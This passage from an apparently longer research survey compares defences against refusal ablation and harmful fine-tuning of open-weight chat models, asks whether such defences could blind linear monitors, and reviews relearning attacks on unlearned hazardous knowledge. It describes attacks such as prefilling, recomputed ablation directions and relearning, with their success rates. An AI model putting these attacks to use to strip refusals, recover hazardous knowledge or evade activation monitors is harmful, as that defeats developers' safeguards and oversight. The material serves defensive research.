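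The separation explains why harmful requests stayed detectable in the ablated models that Llorente-Saguer tested. It also gives defenders a signal to monitor. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2, and it caught 75% of the harmful requests that had got past the model's refusals by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harmfulness signal also changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. But like other filters, such a detector protects only hosted models.

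### Erasing harmful concepts to block jailbreaks

In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat defence against jailbreaks as erasing harmful concepts from a model's representations. They argue that linear methods fail because the boundary between jailbreaks and harmless requests isn't linear. They also offer a theorem that perfect nonlinear erasure is impossible without destroying all useful information. According to the theorem, any non-constant edit that makes activations independent of the concept must change them more than replacing them with their mean would.

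As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with mean 0, where x1 indicates whether a request is harmful and x2 is independent of x1. Setting x1 to 0 makes the activation independent of harmfulness and leaves x2 intact. The mean squared change is the variance of x1, whereas replacing the whole activation with its mean would add the variance of x2 to that change. The damage from erasure depends on how entangled the concept is with useful content, as in Simai and colleagues' toxicity data.

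The practical proposal, COCA (short for concept concentration), doesn't depend on the theorem. It rewrites the training answers so that the model names any unsafe concepts in a request, checks them, and only then refuses or helps. Yang, Chen and colleagues combined this data with two lightweight training methods, LoFiT and ReFT, which learn small changes to a model's internal representations. They compared the results with circuit breakers, which train a model to divert harmful representations, and with affine concept editing. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six kinds of jailbreak and five tests of maths and coding.

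| Method | Jailbreak success | Maths and coding |
|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, ordinary data | 44.9% | 43.6% |
| LoFiT, COCA data | 10.4% | 44.3% |
| ReFT, ordinary data | 44.3% | 43.3% |
| ReFT, COCA data | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.8% | 44.1% |
| Circuit breakers, COCA data | 7.0% | 45.0% |
| Affine concept editing | 9.3% | 7.3% |

COCA data clearly helped LoFiT and ReFT resist jailbreaks without lowering their scores in maths and coding. It also reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals of safe requests from 32.8% to 21.2%. Replacing the specific concepts with one generic phrase made every kind of jailbreak more successful. Circuit breakers resisted jailbreaks even better, but Yang, Chen and colleagues object that they make the model respond to harmful prompts with nonsense. Affine editing blocked most jailbreaks but ruined the model's performance in maths and coding, perhaps because it pushed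 harmless requests towards refusal too.

After COCA training, the model states the harmful concept in words, and plots of its activations show harmful and harmless requests further apart than before. Harmfulness therefore remains detectable, even though COCA calls its goal erasure. This helps the model refuse, but a clearer linear separation might also make a refusal direction easier to find for someone editing the model. The experiments didn't test that risk because they only used prompt attacks.

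### Safety subspaces and useful ones

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety occupies its own subspace of the weights, which a developer could protect while the rest of the model changes. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the strongest directions in the difference as the candidate safety subspace.

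They first fine-tuned the models separately on maths problems and on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the candidate subspace. The candidate subspace preserved more of the gain in maths than random subspaces of the same size, but also more of the increase in harmfulness. They next fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. In the smallest Qwen model, this raised maths accuracy from 47% to 60% and harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the change along the stronger half of the candidate directions gave 55% and 1.80, while a random subspace of equal size gave 52% and 1.68. Any training, whether useful or harmful, seems to have a large effect along the candidate directions.

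A third experiment compared the main directions of the weight changes with each other. If safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful fine-tuning should overlap the most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite ways, but they never did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a defence that filters out a safety subspace will lose usefulness roughly in proportion to the harm it prevents. Their experiments can't rule out a separate safety subspace that their methods missed, but they are evidence against the ones that existing defences use.

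In the fourth experiment, activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from maths prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety isn't linearly separable, but this goes further than the evidence. Two groups of activations can fill the same 100-dimensional subspace, and so overlap completely, while their means differ along one direction inside it. A linear probe could then tell the groups apart, and an edit could remove that direction. The overlap measure would miss this difference in means, which is the kind that refusal ablation removes.

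## Tampering tests of protected refusal

Refusal ablation works on almost every ordinary chat model researchers have tested, and anyone can apply it to a downloaded copy. Several groups have therefore tried to build models that keep refusing after someone edits them. Their defences look strong in some tests and nearly useless in others, partly because the tests use different attacks and different measures of success.

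### What a tampering test has to score

In a tampering test, researchers apply a defence to a chat model, attack the model by changing its weights or activations, and then give it harmful requests not used to build the defence. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to designing a building for several times its expected load. Tests that only vary the prompt give a lower bound on the harm a model can do, because someone with the weights can use stronger attacks.

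Tampering tests can measure how often the attacked model gives a harmful answer, usually as judged by another model, but a model that writes gibberish, dodges every question or refuses everything also scores low on harm. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in Llama-3.2-1B after latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while an adversary perturbs its activations. The model's average harm after attacks was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it refused about 87% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

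They therefore combine several measurements in one composite score:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU).

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Because the score uses the minimum of the three behaviour measures, good grammar can't make up for constant refusals. The over-refusing model above scores 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 = 0.087, far below the 0.376 of the same model with no defence.

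A test can also overstate the harm. In *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B reduced its accuracy on a harder version of MMLU from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may agree to a dangerous request but be unable to help with it. Hossain and colleagues therefore count only attacks that lower the model's accuracy by at most 10% of its original value.

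### Defences against harmful fine-tuning

Most early work on tamper resistance assumed that an attacker would fine-tune the model on harmful data. At each training step, tampering attack resistance (TAR) simulates several updates of such fine-tuning, measures how far the resulting model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that preference. A second loss keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to what they were. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) report in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that users can still fine-tune a TAR model on harmless data, such as economics texts.

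SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. A small training step of size η on harmful data changes the loss on harmless data by about −η times the dot product of the two losses' gradients. SEAM trains the model until these gradients point in opposing directions, which makes the dot product negative, so each step on harmful data raises the loss on harmless data.

Both defences leave open an easier attack. Pretrained models already have much harmful knowledge, and fine-tuning often just removes the refusals that keep them from sharing it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested refusal ablation and prefilling, neither of which involves training. In prefilling, the attacker writes the agreeable first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from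 the BeaverTails benchmark that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully.

| Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |

Refusal ablation does not trigger SEAM's defense because it takes no gradient steps. The attack also barely affected the SEAM model's general ability, with MMLU accuracy falling from 63.0% to 61.5%. Combining attacks also helped against smaller models. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM, refusal ablation succeeded 41% of the time alone and 80% of the time with prefilling.

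The figures for refusal ablation count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it, but someone publishing one altered model has to choose a single version. When Kuo and colleagues used a version they had picked on separate requests, the success rate was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR.

TAR may be weaker than it appears, though. Its MMLU accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, so part of its resistance may come from damage to the model. The paper also gives two very different results for the full search against TAR on another benchmark, HarmBench: 33% in the main comparison and 77% in a breakdown by number of attempts. In a separate experiment that used BeaverTails and a different judge model, refusal ablation succeeded against TAR 83% of the time.

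*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found the same weakness in three other open-weight models. One came from a project that builds safety into pretraining, and another had a self-destructive safeguard. Refusal ablation substantially increased harmful answers, and so did combining a malicious system prompt with prefilling.

These defences also do poorly against the attack they were built to resist. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had defences, and tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model and the ninth perturbs its activations, but none is refusal ablation. For every model, at least one attack produced a harm score above 0.74 within the 10% limit on lost accuracy. TAR lowered the worst-case score by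 0.12, but it reduced accuracy on the harder version of MMLU from about 45% to 18% before any attack. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Weak test attacks explain some of the optimism in earlier papers. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against an attack with few training steps and little harmful data, it cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher for every model and setting they tried. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that researchers mostly evaluate these defences against fixed attacks not adapted to the defence.

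### Training refusal to survive the edit

The most direct defence against refusal ablation is to apply it during training. ReFAT and DeepRefusal both sometimes remove an estimated refusal direction and train the model to refuse anyway. Kuo and colleagues' ART is more adversarial. It finds the ablation that would make harmful answers most likely, computes how the ablated model's weights should change to make those answers less likely, and applies that change to the original weights. A second loss trains the model to keep giving safe answers without ablation.

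Kuo and colleagues summarize ART's benefit as 10 to 20 percentage points, but their detailed results vary more widely. On Gemma-3-1B, ART alone reduced the success of refusal ablation from 93% to 49%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. On the same model, it reduced ablation success from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone left the success of harmful fine-tuning unchanged at about 77%. Combining it with TAR lowered that to 43%, but refusal ablation still succeeded 67% of the time.

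How well ReFAT protects refusal depends on the attack and the model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested the publicly released ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. Standard refusal ablation succeeded only 4.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% on the undefended model, but an automated search over many versions of the ablation succeeded 85.3% of the time. The ReFAT model also answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that look harmful, down from 94.8%. When Muhamed and colleagues trained other models with ReFAT themselves, standard ablation succeeded 8.4% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 57.6% on Mistral-7B.

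Brugere and colleagues suggest that this fragility arises because a model trained this way learns to refuse without one particular estimate of the refusal direction, while its activations on harmful and harmless prompts stay as far apart as before. An attacker can then compute a new direction from the defended model. The earlier evidence on refusal cones supports this explanation.

### Moving the signal and adding decoys

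AMRA, proposed by Truong (2026) in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that the refusal signal appears somewhere unexpected. Suppose r is the refusal direction, with length 1, and a is a random vector, the alias. Where a layer used to add y to the residual stream, it now adds

y + (r · y)(a − r).

An output of 3r therefore becomes 3a. AMRA then corrects the later matrices that read from the stream so that they respond to the alias roughly as they responded to the original signal.

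Because this edit is linear, it moves the difference between the class means without removing it. If harmful and harmless activations used to differ by 3r, they now differ by 3a, and an attacker can find this new difference by averaging activations from the edited model. Muhamed and colleagues saw this happen with other linear methods of hiding the refusal direction. For example, when a defence rotated the direction, attacks that recomputed it succeeded 68% of the time.

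Truong reports better results for AMRA, using a score that is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. On Gemma-2-9B, refusal ablation lowered the undefended model's score from 7.1 to −16.0, but the AMRA model's only from 7.2 to −1.3. The defence also made Gemma much less capable, with accuracy on school maths problems dropping from 56.2% to 33.6%. It reduced Llama-3-8B's ability only slightly, but even the undefended Llama model kept a score of 5.7 after the attack, which suggests that the attack was too weak to test the defence properly. Neither AMRA nor any other defence added after release helps once the original weights are public, since an attacker can start from those.

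Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a louder one next to it. It takes over a few little-used neurons in each of several layers. Each neuron reads an activation's position a along the refusal direction and writes an amount proportional to

βa² / (1 + e^(−βa))

along a decoy direction perpendicular to refusal, where β sets how sharply the neuron responds. With β = 1, a position of 4 produces a decoy of 15.7, while a position of 1 produces only 0.7. Harmful and harmless requests that sit at those positions differ by 3 along the refusal direction but by 15 along the decoy. The difference in means now points mostly at the decoy, and its cosine with the refusal direction is only 0.20.

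Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound on this overlap. They put differences between harmful and harmless activations into the columns of a matrix and suppose that the attacker removes its k strongest directions, as measured by its singular values. If the decoys are exactly perpendicular to refusal, then

overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σ_k − ρ),

provided that σ_k is greater than ρ. Here σ_k is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy pattern, ρ is the size of everything else in the matrix, and ρ_R is the part of the remainder that lies along refusal. An overlap of 0 means that the attacker removes nothing along refusal, and 1 means that some removed direction coincides with it. In the example, the bound is 3 / (15 − 3) = 0.25, a little above the true value of 0.20.

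A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. If an activation contains the refusal signal but no decoy, removing the attacker's direction leaves 96% of the signal's squared length. But where both signals are present, removing the whole difference in means makes the class means equal, by the theorem behind LEACE. This also removes the average difference along refusal, however large the decoy is. Refusal can then survive only if it depends on something other than those means, such as nonlinear traces or signals elsewhere in the network. The bound also covers only one fixed set of measurements, as Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the model and measures again.

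DDO worked well against attackers who measure the refusal direction only once. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success of standard refusal ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%, and that of the automated search from 88.7% to 18%. The optimisation takes about two minutes on one GPU, and the model still answered 91.6% of harmless requests that look harmful. When the attacker recomputed the direction after each removal, up to eight times, worst-case success rose to 65%. Other defences were also vulnerable, with worst-case success of 58% against the best of them, 60% against ReFAT and 75% against circuit breakers.

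Protecting against the removal of several directions at once means dividing the decoys' strength among them. If the total strength is fixed at B, the k-th strongest decoy can't exceed B/√k, so covering four directions halves the strength available for each. One version of DDO held the attack success rate to 4% when the attacker removed a single direction, but the rate rose to 39% when the attacker removed 16.

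### INSEP

INSEP, published in November 2026, comes closest to the idea of using erasure for protection. It trains the model until harmful and harmless activations overlap along the direction that refusal ablation would remove. Let p be an activation's position along the difference in means at the last token of the prompt. INSEP measures separability in a layer as

d = (mean of p for harmful − mean of p for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless).

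A large d means that the two groups are far apart relative to their spread. Because d is a ratio, shrinking all the model's activations doesn't by itself lower it. Training recomputes the direction from every batch, as an attacker would after each update, and averages d over the layers where it is largest.

Erasing the difference alone could also erase refusal, so the training loss has three more terms. These reward the original model's refusals of harmful requests, its answers to harmless ones, and refusal even when an attacker has prefilled an agreeable opening. INSEP trains only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen original model.

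At each training step, INSEP also searches for the prompts that are hardest to hide. It draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, whitens their activations, and finds the axis along which the harmful ones lie farthest from the harmless average, relative to their spread. From each class it picks the 64 prompts that make the two groups most separable along that axis. It has to fix an axis first because, with more dimensions than prompts, every batch has some direction that separates it perfectly.

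Brugere and colleagues show that when the prompts in each class are ordered along the axis, the best subset of 64 is always a consecutive run, because skipping a prompt for a more distant one raises the spread faster than it moves the average. Each class has 65 such runs, so a search needs to check only 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs, rather than about 10³⁷ subsets per class.

The search matters less than the rest of the method. On Qwen2.5-7B, the full method had a composite score of 0.878, compared with 0.856 for random selection with a heavier weight on separability. Removing separability from both the loss and the selection lowered the score to 0.692, still well above the undefended model's 0.471. So on this model, slightly more than half of the improvement came from training the model to keep refusing and answering as before, including after a prefilled opening. Without the term for harmless answers,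 harm stayed low, but the score fell to 0.486 because some of the resulting models were incoherent or refused too much.

### Seven defences under five attacks

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight chat models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks. Four edit the weights: standard refusal ablation, affine concept editing, removal of many local directions, and an automated search. The fifth is prefilling. They trained each defence three times on each model and repeated three of the attacks three times on each defended model, because randomness in training or in the attack can change the outcome. The table gives averages over the models. The worst-case score uses only the most successful attack on each defended model.

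| Defence | Average harm | Composite | Worst-case composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

Harm alone would rank AMRA second-best, but its composite is the lowest because it badly damaged several models. With AMRA applied, only 17% of Gemma-2-2B's answers addressed the question.

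The comparison isn't entirely neutral, since INSEP's inventors also designed the score. They ran each defence with default settings, which suit some methods poorly. To check how much this mattered, they trained about a hundred versions of each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B. Tuning helped AMRA most, raising its score from 0.416 to 0.743, but even the best tuned rival, circuit breakers, scored 0.763, below the 0.864 of INSEP with default settings. INSEP is also the only defence with a training term built for prefilling, but leaving out that attack barely changes its lead over the next-best defence, ART (0.789 to 0.540). INSEP's clearest weaknesses were on Mistral-7B, where circuit breakers had a slightly better worst-case score, and on Phi-4, where INSEP refused about 22% of harmless requests. DDO appeared too late for the comparison and was tested on other models and benchmarks, so nobody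 knows whether it is stronger than INSEP.

Two kinds of attacker remain a serious problem. One uses harmful fine-tuning, which Brugere and colleagues left out of their main comparison but tested in a short run on Llama-3.2-1B. The model's harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence, so INSEP made practically no difference. None of the other defences helped noticeably either, and four of them did slightly worse than no defence.

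They also didn't test an attacker who uses optimisation to find a new refusal direction in the defended model. Wollschläger and colleagues found their refusal cones with that kind of search, which doesn't need a difference in means. The existing results suggest that attacks get stronger as they move away from the quantity INSEP suppresses. Removing many local directions was the most damaging attack on four of the eight models. On Llama-3.2-1B, an attacker who also searched over token positions raised worst-case harm to 0.328. Training INSEP to cover five positions reduced this to 0.133.

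### What carries refusal after the overlap

The nonlinear traces that linear erasure leaves behind are a flaw when a developer wants to remove a concept, but INSEP uses them to protect refusal. INSEP works only if the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using information that the attacker's projection doesn't remove, and nonlinear traces would serve that purpose well.

However, a linear classifier can still distinguish the two classes after INSEP. Brugere and colleagues tested one layer of Llama-3.2-1B with requests that they had not used to fit the classifiers. Along the difference in means, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance. A linear classifier that accounts for the covariance of the activations still had an AUROC of 0.999. The class means had moved much closer together but hadn't merged, so the activations didn't linearly guard harmfulness. In a longer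 training run on the same model, the gap along the attacker's direction shrank from 2.13 to 0.09, while the spread grew from 0.39 to 1.33. A classifier that avoids the noisy directions can still use the remaining difference between the means.

Another attack removes the direction that this better classifier uses. It failed on the protected model, producing harm of 0.036, compared with 0.032 for the ordinary attack. Brugere and colleagues explain that this direction already separates the classes at the first layer of the original model, so it probably tracks the prompt's content rather than the decision to refuse. The geometry of LEACE suggests another reason. Removing the best classifier's direction generally leaves the class means different, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, so this attack wouldn't erase the concept even from an undefended model. On the undefended model, it produced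 harm of 0.395, compared with 0.540 for ordinary refusal ablation.

The ordinary attack's failure is more informative. If the attack removes the whole difference in means at some point, the activations there linearly guard harmfulness, at least on the prompts the attacker measured. Since the INSEP model still refuses, its refusals must then rely on nonlinear traces at that point, on other tokens, or on later layers that recompute harmfulness. Before the attack, nonlinear classifiers could detect harmfulness from the INSEP activations with AUROCs of at least 0.949, but nobody has tested which of these sources the model uses.

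Kuo and colleagues' results seem to favour the opposite strategy. In plots of activations after refusal ablation, TAR kept harmful and harmless requests further apart than SEAM did, and TAR was also harder to attack. Kuo and colleagues suggest that a strong defence depends on the model distinguishing the two kinds of request. This is compatible with INSEP if the model keeps the distinction but stores it away from the direction that attackers estimate. A two-dimensional plot can't establish whether the model does this.

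### Would overlap blind a monitor?

Companies that host models can use linear probes to watch for harmful requests, so a defence that hides harmfulness from attackers could also hide it from the company. On Llama-3.2-1B, a monitor that scores each request along the difference in means would stop working after INSEP, but a new linear classifier trained on the defended model could still detect almost all of the harmful requests in this test. With six times as much INSEP training, that classifier's average AUROC was still 0.996, although the distance between the class means, adjusted for spread, fell from 18.6 to 2.7.

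These figures come from one small model and mostly from the same pool of prompts used to train INSEP. Nobody has measured whether a monitor fitted before the defence still works afterwards, or how well a new one would detect disguised requests at a low false-alarm rate. A defence with a stronger objective might also do more damage to monitoring. Brugere and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues showing that activations can change enough to evade classifiers while the model behaves as before. INSEP's loss penalises separation only along the difference in means. Extending it to every direction a linear probe could use, to defend against stronger attackers, would also train the model to evade linear monitors.

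## Relearning tests on hazardous knowledge

A model that refuses to answer questions about biological weapons may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them, so anyone who gets past the refusal can obtain it. Removing the knowledge is a stronger aim, because a model without it would be of little use to an attacker even if it complied with every request. Fine-tuning could teach the model the knowledge again, but the attacker would have to supply the material, and someone who already has that material needs the model less.

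A developer can remove hazardous knowledge from a model after training, which is called unlearning, or leave it out of the training data. Unlearning takes much less compute because it starts from a finished model, but it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach.

### Retraining on one part and testing on another

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define a fact as removed when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the fact is zero. For example, suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and a developer trained a model in that world and then made it unlearn the date. If the unlearning removed the date, nobody could tell from the final weights whether the model came from that world or ours.

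Nobody can calculate how much information about unlearned facts remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger propose a test. The tester collects facts on one topic that can't be guessed from each other, applies an unlearning method to all of them, and splits them at random into two parts, T and V. The tester then retrains the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. Retraining can't teach the model the facts in V, because the facts in T carry no information about them, so if accuracy on V recovers, those facts were still in the weights.

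Earlier tests mostly measured how quickly a model relearned the same facts it had unlearned. Those results are hard to interpret because there is no agreed speed at which relearning shows that the facts were still there. A defence that slows down all training would also appear to have removed the facts. Holding V out of retraining avoids the need for a speed threshold and lets the tester retrain for much longer without leaking the answers.

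Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, including hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge and the years of historical events. They allowed each method to reduce accuracy on other knowledge by at most 5%. Retraining on T then brought accuracy on V back to at least 88% of the original model's.

That percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that knows nothing gets 25% right on four-option questions. Even so, most of the knowledge had only been hidden. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original model's gain over chance.

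Deeb and Roger found it harder to recover facts they had inserted by fine-tuning, such as made-up birthdays. Benchmarks based on unlearning inserted fictional facts may therefore overstate how robust unlearning is for knowledge from pretraining.

A relearning test can show that knowledge remains but can't prove that it is gone, since a different or longer attack might have recovered it. A failed probe doesn't prove this either.

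### RMU and its reversal

Most of this research uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a proxy measure of knowledge useful in building weapons. The best-known unlearning method for it is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). On hazardous texts, RMU trains the model to move its activations h towards a fixed random vector u by minimising |h − cu|², where c sets the target's length. The later layers then receive noise whenever a hazardous topic comes up. A second loss keeps the activations on harmless texts close to their original values.

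In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested a public RMU version of a 7-billion-parameter chat model. RMU had reduced the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, but its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Light fine-tuning brought the biology score back to 62.4%. An edit to the activations, related to refusal ablation, raised it to 64.7% without retraining, so the edit can't have taught the model anything.

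The knowledge left in the RMU model was easy to recover but nearly undetectable when Łucki and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into a guess at the answer. The best layer got 66.2% right in the original model, but no layer got more than 31.8% right in the RMU model.

The same paper also compares RMU with ordinary safety training that taught the model to refuse on the same topics. This training lowered the biology score to 27.9%, and light fine-tuning raised it to 57.3%. By this measure, RMU was even easier to reverse.

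Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found similar results with other methods and topics. They sort outcomes by whether relearning reverses the loss and whether the model also loses knowledge it should keep. A single round of unlearning usually caused a small loss that relearning reversed. Repeated rounds sometimes ruined the model's performance on everything, and in some of those cases relearning restored it, so even a total collapse in accuracy doesn't show that knowledge is gone. They found only one case in which a targeted loss seemed permanent and the rest of the model stayed intact. They often retrained on the same texts the model was made to forget, so some of the recovery may be new learning. Retraining on other texts also restored performance, but more slowly.

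### Why relearning is so fast

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, trace the problem to unlearning disrupting knowledge that the target fact shares with other facts. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting the fact, but also by forgetting what a capital is or that an answer should come next. When they made a small Llama model unlearn this sentence, the same change weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Unlearning hazardous biology probably damages knowledge of ordinary biology in the same way. An attacker who trains the model on other biology texts repairs that shared knowledge, which also restores the hazardous answers.

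In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the texts to be unlearned. These components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along the few directions that accounted for most of the variance. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions, but it reversed much less of the change along low-variance directions.

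They estimate that after T steps of relearning, the share of the change that has been reversed along a direction with variance s is about

1 − exp(−c s T),

where c depends on the attacker's training settings. If c s T is 3 for some direction, 95% of the change is undone. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, c s T is 0.03 and only 3% is undone.

The formula is easiest to derive for a single linear layer. Suppose a weight multiplies z, an activation's position along one principal component, and unlearning has shifted that weight by e. The layer's output is then wrong by ez. If the attacker minimises half the squared error, the gradient for this weight is ez², which averages es over many texts, where s is the average of z². Each training step of size c therefore removes a fraction cs of the remaining shift. After T steps, the shift is e(1 − cs)^T, which is approximately e·exp(−csT)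 when cs is small.

The formula is only an approximation for a full network. Xiao and colleagues treat the network as linear in its weights and assume that the attacker's texts have the same main directions as the unlearned texts. Their general proof shows that the training signal is stronger along high-variance directions, but they don't derive the exponential return from that. The measurements support the overall pattern better than the exact rate.

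Even if the formula is right, low variance only delays recovery. The direction with a hundredth of the variance would also recover 95% of the change if the attacker trained for a hundred times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that in practice it might never recover, because low-variance directions encode details specific to individual texts. Updates from training on other facts would be inconsistent along these directions and average out. But even if the direction stays changed, training might restore the answers in another way, so the held-out test is still needed.

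Sondej and Yang also found that damage to general performance predicts whether unlearning can be reversed. In 50 unlearning runs, they marked the point at which the model's loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1%. Forgetting that happened before this point survived fine-tuning, but fine-tuning usually reversed later forgetting. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold at which this pattern held, so the exact figure may not carry over to other models. The pattern could help explain why so little forgetting survived in Deeb and Roger's experiments, which allowed far more damage.

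### Projecting the training signal

Three recent methods use projection to keep unlearning away from directions that represent what hazardous texts have in common with other texts, which the developer wants to keep. LEACE removes a concept's direction from the activations while the model runs, whereas these methods remove or shrink the shared directions in the calculations that determine how to change the weights. The finished model contains no eraser, and its activations don't linearly guard any concept.

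Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), Sondej and Yang's method, works on the feed-forward blocks of each layer, where much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored. When a weight matrix receives an activation a, a training step changes the matrix in proportion to g times a, where g is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. The output for another activation a′ then changes in proportion to the dot product a · a′, so unlearning one fact affects others with similar activations.

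Suppose the activation for the capital of France is (10, 1, 0) and the one for Spain is (10, 0, 1), where the first coordinate represents what all questions about capitals share. The dot product of the France activation with itself is 101, and its dot product with the Spain activation is 100. Unlearning France's capital would therefore change the output for Spain 99% as much as the output for France. CIR removes the shared coordinate from the France activation before computing the weight change, leaving (0, 1, 0). The dot products become 1 and 0, so only the output for France changes. That change is also about a hundred times smaller, so the developer has to take larger steps or more of them.

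In a real model, CIR finds the common directions by computing the mean and the main principal components of the activations on the texts to be unlearned. It projects these directions out and does the same for the gradients. Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and results were similar for any number between 12 and 48.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), from Xiao and colleagues, removes the mean and the main components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so only changes along the remaining directions can reduce the loss. CIR can then filter the resulting weight changes, and the two methods work best together.

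*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) shrinks the common directions instead of deleting them. It first trains a temporary adapter on the unwanted material so that the model shows the behaviour clearly. It then adds up the weight changes that unlearning would make, finds the 512 strongest directions in the total, and divides each one by its strength relative to the weakest of the 512, so a direction 100 times as strong as the weakest keeps 1% of its size. Finally, it changes the model's weights in a single step and discards the adapter.

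The variant they now recommend takes the common directions from harmless text and divides each by the square of its strength. This approximates the update that produces the most unlearning for a given effect on harmless text. Dividing directions by their variance also resembles the whitening step in LEACE, although LEACE uses whitening to make the smallest edit that hides a concept.

Measurements in *RepSelect* support the variance account. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions for hazardous biology accounted for 36.4% of the variance on harmless biology texts. Sondej and colleagues translated these directions into words and got common English words and broad terms such as "virus". Within the directions they analysed, these 50 accounted for 34% of the weight change from a relearning attack, 33 to 41% of the change from four standard unlearning methods and about 6% of the change from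 RepSelect.

### How much relearning the new methods withstand

The table gives Xiao and colleagues' results for the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. The scores are the average probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so chance is 25%. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6%, and its MMLU score was 65.1%. MLP Breaking is a loss that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original directions. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that favours weights for which small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

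| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU, CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
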